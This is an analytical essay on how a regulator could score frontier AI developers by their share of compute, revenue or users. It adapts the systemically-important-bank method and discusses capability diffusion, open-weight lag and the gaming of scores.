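The regulator could instead admit every developer above an absolute floor. A company could then tell from its own records whether it belongs, without knowing anything about its rivals. New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, starts from such a floor, 10²⁶ operations for training a model. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 is above it and GPT-5 a little below. OpenAI may well have passed the floor with a model released since GPT-5, but the public estimates aren't enough to tell.

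DeepSeek-V4-Pro is at about a tenth of the floor. If DeepSeek's training runs grew as fast as those at the frontier, DeepSeek would cross the floor in about 17 months. A sample with a fixed floor therefore tends to gain members every year.

A floor can also be an amount of money. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of $1 billion in yearly spending on the research and development of general-purpose AI. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, far above that floor. SpaceX's AI division, which includes the former xAI, reported $1.18 billion for 2024, but that figure also covers development of the social network X, so an outsider can't tell whether xAI alone met the floor that year. It almost certainly did in 2025, when spending grew sharply.

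A revenue floor would miss a laboratory that has a lot of compute but no product. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to make money on the financial markets. That developer might eventually have enough revenue to qualify, but one still preparing its first model would have none. SpaceXAI is the closest of the five to this case. In early 2026, its revenue was less than 5% of OpenAI's, according to Mreža's *OpenAI i Anthropic grade duopol povijesnom brzinom*, a Croatian magazine article based on Epoch's data. SpaceXAI had about 35% as much compute as OpenAI. A floor based on compute or research spending is better for finding such companies.

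### Carry-over and judgement

Under the bank rules, a firm designated one year stays in the next year's sample. If an AI regulator copied this rule and had designated all five developers in the narrow sample, SpaceXAI would be the one most likely to stay in only because of the rule. Its parent has begun to rent chips to other developers, and if Microsoft or Amazon overtook SpaceXAI in compute, it would no longer be among the five largest. The rule would keep it in the sample as a sixth member.

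It isn't clear how long carry-over should last. A developer that stopped training tomorrow might be far behind the frontier within a year, but if it had released open-weight models, people could keep running them indefinitely. The regulator might want to keep such a company in the sample, although a member with no current compute adds nothing to the total and scores zero.

Supervisors could also add companies that matter more than their size suggests, which today would mainly be Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai would be obvious candidates. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities, about six or seven months behind the best closed models.

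Epoch has already had to choose which developers to include in its own data. It wants to cover those with the most compute and also smaller ones whose models are globally competitive, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. But all five developers it covers so far are American. Epoch says that it knows the American industry better and that the selection largely reflects how far its research has got. A supervisor with the power to add companies would face the same difficulty, because it can't score a company without data.

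A combination would probably work best. A floor could determine who has to report, and supervisors could add the few companies below it that have unusually capable models. A fixed N adds little to that, and the regulator would have to defend its choice of N.

### Laboratory or parent company

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has far more chips than DeepMind uses. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 4.98 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and had 3.42 million running, of which DeepMind used 1.58 million. Meta owned 2.31 million and had 1.72 million running, while its laboratory used about a million, including a few that it may have rented. The companies use the other chips to serve cloud customers or to select the posts and advertisements that people see.

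If the regulator counted every running chip that Google and Meta own, Google would score 3,936 and rank first by a wide margin. OpenAI would fall from 2,845 to 2,006, and SpaceXAI from 1,004 to 708, which is below the cut-off.

Whether to count the laboratory or its parent company depends on which harm the regulator wants to prevent. The laboratory's compute is the relevant figure if the worry is a harmful model, since the chips Alphabet uses to sort advertisements don't make DeepMind's models more capable. The parent matters more if the worry is a bankruptcy that leaves thousands of businesses without a service, because Alphabet can pay DeepMind's bills in a bad year and no company backs OpenAI in the same way. The parent's chips are also a rough guide to how fast the laboratory could grow, because Alphabet could reassign some of them to DeepMind without buying more.

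A parent company's total compute is much easier to measure than its AI lab's share. Epoch's 90% interval for Google's whole fleet runs from 4.25 to 5.85 million H100 equivalents. The interval for DeepMind is proportionally wider, from 1.01 to 2.55 million, because Epoch has to estimate how Google divides its chips. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch assumes that DeepMind's models account for about 35% of that half and 57% of the other, and describes the second percentage as perhaps its most uncertain figure. A regulator could demand the real split, but it would have to define which work counts as DeepMind's, including whether to count the use of DeepMind's models in Google's search engine.

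Under New York's law, a developer counts as large if its revenue, combined with that of its parent and other affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. A scoring rule could similarly decide membership in the sample by the size of the whole group, so that a laboratory can't stay out by being a small subsidiary, and then calculate the laboratory's share from its own compute.

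### Rented chips, cloud companies and chip makers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a separate ownership dataset, counts rented chips towards the cloud company. A regulator who used ownership as the indicator would therefore give OpenAI and Anthropic scores close to zero.

Counting compute by who uses it solves that problem but requires deciding how to treat each contract. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e. If they had made the deal before the end of 2025, it would have moved 457 points from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, raising Anthropic's score from 1,942 to 2,399 and lowering SpaceXAI's from 1,004 to 547, without changing any other developer's score.

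Chips that a cloud company uses to run a developer's models for the cloud company's own customers are harder to classify. Epoch includes them for Anthropic, which pays for them and books all the revenue. It excludes them for OpenAI, which didn't pay for the chips and before 2026 booked only a fifth of the revenue from such products. Epoch thinks including them might raise OpenAI's compute by up to 25%. A 25% increase would raise OpenAI's score in the narrow sample from 2,845 to 3,320, purely because of a different accounting convention.

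A long outage at one of the big cloud companies could stop several developers from serving their customers at once, which is a reason to include cloud companies in the sample. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But if the regulator added all of Amazon's chips to a sample that already included Anthropic, it would count the chips that Anthropic rents from Amazon twice.

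Nvidia is an even more extreme case. It had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, about two thirds of all the AI compute sold, and those chips are in other companies' data centres. Only the chips it kept to train its own models would count in a sample of developers, so its score would barely reflect how much the industry depends on it. A regulator worried about that dependence would do better to rank chip makers and cloud companies on lists of their own.

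### Chinese and open-weight developers

The bank sample includes nineteen Chinese banks because each bank reports to its own national supervisor, and the supervisors share the results through the Basel Committee. No such arrangement exists for AI, so an American or European regulator would have to leave Chinese developers out or estimate their compute from outside.

Leaving Chinese companies out of the sample shrinks the denominator, but this affects OpenAI's score less than the uncertainty about OpenAI's own compute could. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' combined share of the AI compute sold in recent years at just over 5%, or about a million H100e. If the regulator added all of that to the narrow sample, OpenAI's score would fall from 2,845 to about 2,450.

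The estimate for China excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that trade figures are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia. If rented and smuggled chips doubled the Chinese total, OpenAI would score about 2,150. Epoch doubts that smugglers bring in the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to come close to the American companies.

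The sample also determines which developers get a score, and leaving Chinese developers out does much more harm there. DeepSeek and Z.ai would have no score, although anyone in New York or London can download their models. Even if they were included and the data were perfect, their scores based on revenue share would be small, because China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

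Open-weight developers raise a further problem about whose compute to count. When a hospital or start-up runs a downloaded model on its own chips, the developer may not know those chips exist. An indicator based on all compute would credit that compute to whoever runs the model. An indicator based on training compute avoids this problem because the developer did the training itself.

Companies other than the original developer can train an open-weight model further after its release. New York's calculation includes both a model's original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer. Under a literal reading, a small company that slightly modified someone else's very large model could become a frontier developer. It would still avoid most of the heavier duties because of the revenue test. But a regulator using a share-of-sample score would have to avoid counting the original training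 run again for every company that modified the model.

### Lists that already exist

A regulator could start from one of several existing groups of AI companies. Laws in three American states define some of these groups. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act take effect at the start of 2027. All three make large developers publish safety frameworks or meet similar requirements. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, while Illinois adds independent audits. The final text of New York's law matches some of California's key definitions, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The three laws should therefore cover much the same companies.

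The statutes set tests instead of naming companies. New York may come closest to having an official list, because large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the register opened on 10 November 2026, and names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must sign up. Google and Meta easily meet the revenue test, and so does SpaceX, which charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for Colossus. The companies know better than outsiders whether they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, though Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 suggests that the former xAI has.

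DeepSeek would probably be exempt because it uses too little compute. Being based in Hangzhou wouldn't necessarily exempt it, because the law covers models that operate even partly in New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. But making it register would be much harder than making a company in San Francisco do so.

Two other groups are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September 2026, as NDTV Profit reported. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that works on the safety of advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

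Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all signed the accord and joined the Forum. They also appear in Epoch's data on compute, where Google and Meta are represented by their laboratories. The lists differ on other companies. Nvidia signed the accord although it mainly supplies the other signatories, while Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but didn't sign the accord. Neither group includes a Chinese developer. Companies can also leave a voluntary group whenever they like, and if the group were the sample, each departure would raise the remaining members' scores.

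### Coverage by company or by model

A share-of-sample score makes sense only if the company is the right thing to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it is in a paper that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published in July 2025. They want the law to apply to a developer based on characteristics of the company, such as its research spending, and to cover all of that developer's activities together.

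Part of their argument is that models change too quickly for a legal definition to keep up. Their example is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more computation on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and programming but would almost certainly not have been covered by the bill.

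They also doubt that regulators can measure training compute consistently. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, and it isn't clear whether that computation should count. It also isn't clear how to count a run that fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, or a model that keeps learning after its release. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state and not in another. Measuring a developer's share of training compute would be just as difficult, since every developer in the sample would have to count compute the same way.

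Ball and Ramakrishnan's other main point is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. It might combine a very capable model that contains little biological knowledge with a weaker one that contains too much. Rules for individual models wouldn't cover these dangers. They compare AI developers with banks and insurers, whose products change constantly. American law often regulates these businesses at the company level. Drugs, by contrast, usually stay the same after they leave the factory, so it makes sense to approve them one by one.

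A threshold based on company spending also has practical advantages. It spares start-ups, and officials without technical training can understand it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, and that these firms will change more slowly than their models.

The main reply is that a small company can have a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's own evidence against compute thresholds supports this. If better methods let a developer build a strong model with less compute, the developer also spends less money and may stay below a $1 billion threshold. A company can also save most of the cost by starting from an open-weight model. Z.ai is six or seven months behind the leaders in cyber capabilities, which suggests that the gap between the largest developers and others isn't very long.

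This reply is weaker for capabilities that nobody has had before. Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so the first developer to reach a new level will usually be a large one, and coverage by company will usually include it. Coverage by company is much less reliable for the developers that follow. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that rules for models are useless, and they allow for other designs, including one in which a test based on a model brings the whole company under the law.

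New York combines the two approaches, but this only partly meets the objection. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a basic report on it and notify the state of serious incidents, whatever the developer's revenue. The heavier duties, such as registration and a public safety framework, apply only if the developer also has revenue above $500 million. A small company with a dangerous model that took less computation to train meets neither threshold. To cover it, the law would need to accept evidence of what the model can do as an alternative to the size of the training run or the company.

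## What a share shows when capability spreads to more developers

A small company can end up with a dangerous model because capabilities spread, a process researchers call diffusion. The first developer to train a model that can break into computer networks, for example, probably won't be the only one for long. Diffusion has two main causes. Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper every year, so developers with smaller budgets can reach it. Some developers also release open-weight models, which others can use without paying to train their own.

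A developer's share of the sample may fall, stay the same or even rise while this happens, depending on how the capability spreads.

### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys a better model, so the developers with the largest budgets reach levels nobody has reached before.

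They write the performance p of a model as a function of the investment i in dollars:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The inner function, f_h, converts dollars into operations and depends on the price of hardware. The outer function, f_a, converts operations into performance and depends on the quality of the algorithms. As both improve over time, the investment i needed to reach a given performance p falls, which is the access effect, and the performance that a given investment buys rises, which is the performance effect.

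The access effect can be very large. Training a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, so better hardware cut the cost roughly fourfold, and better software cut it by the remaining factor of fifty.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. A model gains a given capability once its performance passes a certain level. The large investor reaches that level first, the company second and the individual last, but by then the large investor has a much better model. They therefore expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first at the largest developers and then spread to others.

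They allow for exceptions. Some specialised models need little compute from the start, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, from the same year, took about 3,000 times as much. In a sample of just those two models, AlphaFold's share would have been about 3 basis points.

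Large investors can also lose their lead where performance has a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can improve it by almost nothing. But in most of AI, the leaders have been widening their lead by raising their spending faster than everyone else and keeping their best methods secret.

### How far behind the followers are

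One measure of diffusion is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best closed models for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. On Epoch's capabilities index, the open-weight models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

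Epoch used a lenient test, which counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. Epoch also thinks its figures may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The leading laboratories also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

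Other measurements mostly give longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In a test of reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked only at hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through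 most of 2025.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. The results also don't show whether open-weight models will soon match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. There is some evidence that matching them is taking longer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

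If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind the best closed models, they will match the best closed model of any given date within a year. On the timetable used for global banks, a score based on that date would take effect only after two years.

Developers that train their own models depend on how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, and estimates of that rate vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the yearly reduction. Most of the central figures are between a factor of 3 and a factor of 20, but with error bars the range runs from 1.1 to 300. The article's own guess is about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Most estimates rest on few models, and some assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time. In one case, that assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as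 nine times too high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that agree on a factor of about 3 or 4.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured catch-up more directly. For each of a dozen capability levels, Scher looked up the least compute anyone had used to reach it and calculated how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. But results for single levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, which suggests the method is unstable. One reader objected that the average depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models that used a lot of compute for what they could do. Without them, the average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold. Scher expects a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold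 to 200-fold.

The uncertainty makes a large difference for the five invented developers. Suppose that A has just used its 40 units to train the best model in the world, and that nobody's compute changes. Each of the other developers can match that model once the compute needed to do so falls to the amount that developer has. The table shows how many months that takes at four annual rates of improvement.

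| Developer | Units | 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year | 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 10 | 24 | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 36 | 23 | 11 | 6 |

If every developer's compute also grew fivefold a year, E would need only about nine months even at the 3× rate.

These times may be too short for the smaller developers. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in the main phase of training to innovations that save more as compute increases. In one of the group's experiments, which Epoch AI describes, replacing an older type of neural network with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3. At thirty times the scale, the same change cut it by a factor of 26. E might therefore gain less than A from the same idea. But the experiments used tiny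 models, and the figures for large ones are bold extrapolations.

### What happens to A's score

The number of developers at A's level can grow from one to five in three ways. In the table, "A's original level" means the best model that a developer could train with 40 units at the start.

| Case | A's score | Developers at A's original level or above |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 1 |
| B, C, D and E each increase their compute to 40 units | 2,000 | 5 |
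| Training gets ten times cheaper and nobody's compute changes | 4,000 | 5 |
| The cost of training halves, A's compute grows tenfold and everyone else's fivefold | 5,714 | 5 |

When the other four increase their compute to 40 units each, the total doubles to 200 and A's score halves. B's score also falls, from 3,000 to 2,000, while those of C, D and E rise to 2,000. When training takes a tenth of the compute, A's original model needs only 4 units, so even E can train it, but no score changes. In the last case, that model needs 20 units and E has 25. A's score rises because A has pulled further ahead, even though all its rivals can now train a model that only A could train before.

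If A made its model open-weight, A's score would also stay at 4,000. The other four could use the model immediately, and so could anyone else with the chips to run it.

The fall from 4,000 to 2,000 makes sense if the regulator worries about A going out of business. At the start, A's customers would have to turn to four developers with 60 units between them, none of which has a model as good as A's. After the catch-up, they could turn to four developers with 160 units and equally good models. A's failure would do less damage, and that is what the bank score is meant to estimate. (This assumes that the rivals have chips to spare and that customers can move their software without much trouble.)

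The same fall is misleading if the regulator worries about what a single model can do. If each developer with a model at A's level independently has a 1% chance per year of letting criminals steal it, the yearly chance of at least one theft is 1% with one such developer, 4.9% with five and 18% with twenty. Each theft would do as much harm as before, and A is no less likely to suffer one, so nothing justifies halving A's score. A fixed cut-off makes this worse, because if enough developers catch up, their scores all fall below it.

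More developers with strong models could also mean better defences. Pilz and colleagues suggest leading developers could use their more advanced models to find security holes before anyone exploits them with weaker ones. They are less hopeful about biology, where even an advanced model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

Even in computer security, defenders may have little time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could do this without being an AI developer, and so without appearing in any sample of developers.

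### Why capability can't be divided into shares

A developer's share of total capability depends on where the scale's zero is set. Since capability is what spreads, a regulator might want to score it directly, and could do so by adding up the numbers that Epoch's capabilities index gives to models. Suppose that the best models of two developers have 167 and 162 points. The total is 329, so their shares are 51% and 49%. Measured from 160 instead of zero, the models have 7 and 2 points, and the shares are 78% and 22%. Measured from 165, the second model has −3 points, and the shares make no sense.

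None of these starting points is more correct than the others, because the index has no natural zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the index's statistical method, which puts models' capability and tests' difficulty on a single scale. A model's expected result on a test depends on the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty. If Epoch added 100 to every capability and every difficulty, the differences would stay the same and the index would fit the test results exactly as well.

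Epoch AI fixes its scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It calls the absolute values "meaningless by themselves" and recommends using them only to compare models. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10.

On the current scale, the shares would also hide almost every difference between developers. GPT-4, from March 2023, has about 126 points in Epoch AI's data, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has about 162. In a sample of these two models, GPT-4 would have a share of 44%, even though it is far less capable.

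A capability measure would need more than a natural zero for shares of it to be meaningful. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When Epoch launched its index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of this horizon. A 20-hour horizon is twice as long as a 10-hour one, so ratios of horizons are meaningful. But two models that can each do 10-hour tasks can't necessarily do a 20-hour task between them. Whereas the total exposures of 75 banks are an actual sum of money, the total of all developers' horizons doesn't measure anything real, so a developer's share of it doesn't either.

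### What compute, revenue and users leave out

Compute, revenue and users do have a natural zero, and a regulator can add them up across developers, but each leaves out part of what matters about the spread of capability.

A developer's share of compute doesn't reflect how efficiently it uses that compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, one eighty-sixth as much as Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on the capabilities index and Grok 4 scores 147.4, so they are about equally capable. In a sample of these two models, Kimi K2.5 would have 115 basis points of the compute, which is below the cut-off for banks. This pair is an extreme example. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Grok 4 was probably inefficient even when it was new.

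Some of the reduction in training compute comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The usual way of counting leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. A developer that distils a rival's model therefore gets a low score for a capability that took a lot of compute to create.

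Revenue is a better guide to how much businesses depend on a developer, since they pay for what they use, but revenue also depends on price. AISI found that on hacking tasks both models could solve every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28. If Anthropic and DeepSeek sold the same amount of this work at those prices, DeepSeek would get about 2% of the revenue. DeepSeek would get nothing from people who download the model and run it themselves.

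The number of users is a better measure of how many people would notice a failure. But a student who asks for a recipe counts as much as an engineer who uses the model to help run a power station, and many people use several assistants, so the regulator would count them more than once. The developer of an open-weight model can't count the people who run their own copies. The number of users also matters little for misuse, because one user can be enough to cause harm.

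A regulator could average the three shares, as the Basel Committee averages its categories. That would reduce the effect of any one indicator's faults, but the regulator still could not tell from the average whether one developer or five had a given dangerous capability.

### What a regulator could publish beside the shares

The sample total is the easiest figure to add, because the regulator has to calculate it anyway. If the regulator published total training compute every year, as the Basel Committee publishes its denominators, readers could see growth that shares don't show, though not whether it came from one developer or twenty.

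A concentration index would help with that. The usual one is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. It is the sum of the squares of all the percentage shares, so it is 10,000 for a single firm and 2,000 for five equal ones. For the five developers at the start it is

40² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 2,850

If B and C merged, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise to 3,750, a sign that customers had less choice, although A's score wouldn't change. If all five developers had 40 units each, the index would fall to 2,000.

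The index has the same weakness as the scores because it is calculated from them. It stays at 2,850 when training gets ten times cheaper, and it rises to 3,903 when A grows tenfold and the others grow fivefold. Yet in both cases, five developers end up with a capability that only one had before. A falling index is good news for customers, but a regulator worried about theft or misuse might see it as a warning.

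A count of developers above a fixed level of capability would show the spread directly, and Epoch AI's data allow a rough count. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was the only developer with a model that had reached 150 points on the capabilities index. Google passed that level in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic did in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba followed in April 2026, which raised the count from one to at least six in under nine months.

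Counting the developers that have a model at least as capable as GPT-5 doesn't require a scale with a natural zero, just as setting a pass mark doesn't. But the count is sensitive to small differences. Raising the threshold to 151 points would exclude Alibaba, and lowering it to 149.9 would add Z.ai. The margins of error are several points wide, so the regulator should probably publish a range or mark the developers that are too close to the threshold to classify reliably.

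The count should also separate closed models from open-weight ones. Moonshot's model at this level, Kimi K2.6, is open-weight, which means far more people can run it without any supervision than the count shows.

A general index may also be the wrong measure of a particular danger. Given AISI's warning about other capabilities, it would be safer to keep separate counts, such as the number of developers whose models can complete a certain simulated attack on a company network. The test has to stay the same for the counts to be comparable from year to year. Every developer might pass it within a few years, and the regulator could then add a harder test and keep reporting results on the old one.

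Finally, the regulator could publish how long open-weight models take to match a new closed one. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before the same capabilities become available without safeguards. By most measures the lag has recently been four to eight months, so a yearly figure would often come too late and a quarterly one would be better.

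## How firms can change their own scores and their rivals'

If a high score brings audits or fees, developers will try to lower it. A developer can hold back its growth, or it can change what the regulator counts. Either way, its rivals' scores change too, because every developer's figure is divided by the same sample total.

### What it costs to grow

Write a developer's share as a fraction s, so that A's is 0.4. If the developer grows by a fraction g and nobody else grows, its compute rises from x to x(1 + g) and the total rises from X to X(1 + gs). Its new share is

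s × (1 + g) ÷ (1 + gs)

When a firm with share s of the sample grows by a small proportion g, its share rises by a proportion of about g × (1 − s), and each rival's share falls by about gs. If A, with 40% of the sample, expands by 10%, this rule gives a rise of 6% for A and a fall of 4% for the others, close to the exact figures of 5.8% and 3.8%. If a bank with 2% of its sample expands by 10%, its share rises by almost as much, 9.8%.

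In a small sample, a charge on shares therefore discourages growth least at the largest developers. If the regulator charged every developer $1 million a year per basis point, one more unit of compute would add $59 million to A's annual charge, $69 million to B's and $94 million to E's. To make the increase the same for A as for E, the regulator would have to charge A about 1.6 times as much for each additional basis point.

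A list with a single cut-off gives A even less reason to limit its size. If the cut-off is a score of 1,000, A would have to shrink from 40 units to fewer than 7 to get off the list. D, which scores exactly 1,000, could get off by giving up a hundredth of a unit.

### A race at equal speed

If all five developers grow fivefold, every score and every bill stays the same. At $1 million per point, the regulator collects $10 billion a year however much compute there is. The charge per unit of compute therefore falls from $100 million at the start to $20 million after one year of fivefold growth and $4 million after two.

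A developer could still save money by not growing. If A stayed at 40 units while the others grew fivefold, its score would fall to 1,176 and it would pay $2.8 billion less, which the other four would pay between them. But A would have less compute than B, C or D, and a leading developer would accept that only if the charge were very large. Developers that expect their rivals to keep growing can all grow at the same speed without paying more.

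The bank surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, so a bank that doubles in size while its score stays the same needs twice as much extra equity. But the cost of a yearly audit or a published safety plan wouldn't necessarily rise with a developer's compute.

One reply is that a ranking is meant only to divide duties among firms, and that other rules must limit the total. Ordinary capital requirements apply to banks whether or not they are on the list. An AI regulator could likewise use shares to decide which developers to inspect most closely, and set safety requirements for dangerous models from any developer. This is a good answer as long as those other rules exist. If the share-based charge were the only rule, nothing would restrain growth shared by all developers.

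The bank surcharge doesn't seem to have restrained growth across the sample either. In *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk*, Migueis and Peirce (2025) point out that most of the sample's totals grew faster between 2013 and 2021 than inflation and world economic growth combined, and conclude that the surcharge did not meaningfully limit the growth of large banks.

Migueis and Peirce, who work at the Federal Reserve, also used 276 yearly observations of 40 banks to test whether a bank slows its growth when its score is within about 5% of a bucket boundary. To remove the effect of other banks' growth, they recalculated the scores with the denominators frozen at their 2013 values. They found no significant difference for banks near a boundary.

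There were some differences in single indicators. In one version of the analysis, banks about to move up a bucket increased their trading and available-for-sale securities 18.7 percentage points more slowly than other banks. But the main analysis contains 48 such estimates (twelve indicators, two kinds of boundary and two versions). Six of them are significant at the 10% level, and about five would be expected by chance alone.

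### What banks do at the end of the year

Banks respond much more clearly around the reporting date. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, compared the eight American G-SIBs with 20 other banks in the United States between 2013 and 2019, using changes in 13 indicators in the fourth quarter, which determines the surcharge. The only statistically significant change was in over-the-counter derivatives, whose notional amounts fell by 13.4% at the G-SIBs relative to the other banks.

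The banks lose little business by doing this. Through what traders call compression, a bank can cancel offsetting contracts and replace them with one that has the same market risk but a smaller notional amount. Berry and colleagues used a longer series on interest-rate derivatives, going back to 1996, to compare the years before and after the American surcharge began in 2016. After it began, the G-SIBs' interest-rate swaps fell by about 10% in the fourth quarter relative to other banks', and their forward contracts fell by about 24%.

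European banks shrink in several ways at year-end. In *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) used supervisory data on 166 EU banks to estimate what their scores would have been at the end of every quarter from late 2014 to early 2020. At year-end, scores fell by an average of about 5 points for all the banks and nearly 20 points for G-SIBs. Each bucket is 100 points wide, and some G-SIBs cut their scores by more than 70 points.

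Without these cuts, up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements in at least one year. Three of them would have joined the list, and the other ten would have been in a higher bucket. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the 13 banks saved more than €31 billion in capital a year. Several banks dropped below the same boundary every December and were above it again by March.

Garcia and colleagues had no quarterly data for banks outside the EU, so they had to make assumptions about the sample totals used as denominators. In their most extreme scenario, window dressing by banks everywhere cut those totals by 15% in the last quarter of each year. The European G-SIBs' average score then rose by 30 points at year-end, although the banks had shrunk. Even so, 11 banks would have faced a higher requirement at another time of year.

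A bank that leaves its balance sheet unchanged therefore gets a higher score when the others shrink theirs. The same could happen among the five AI developers. If A, C, D and E each hid a tenth of their compute and B reported honestly, B's score would rise from 3,000 to 3,226. B could get back to 3,000 by hiding a tenth as well. The regulator would then see the original five scores, even though 10% of the total compute was hidden.

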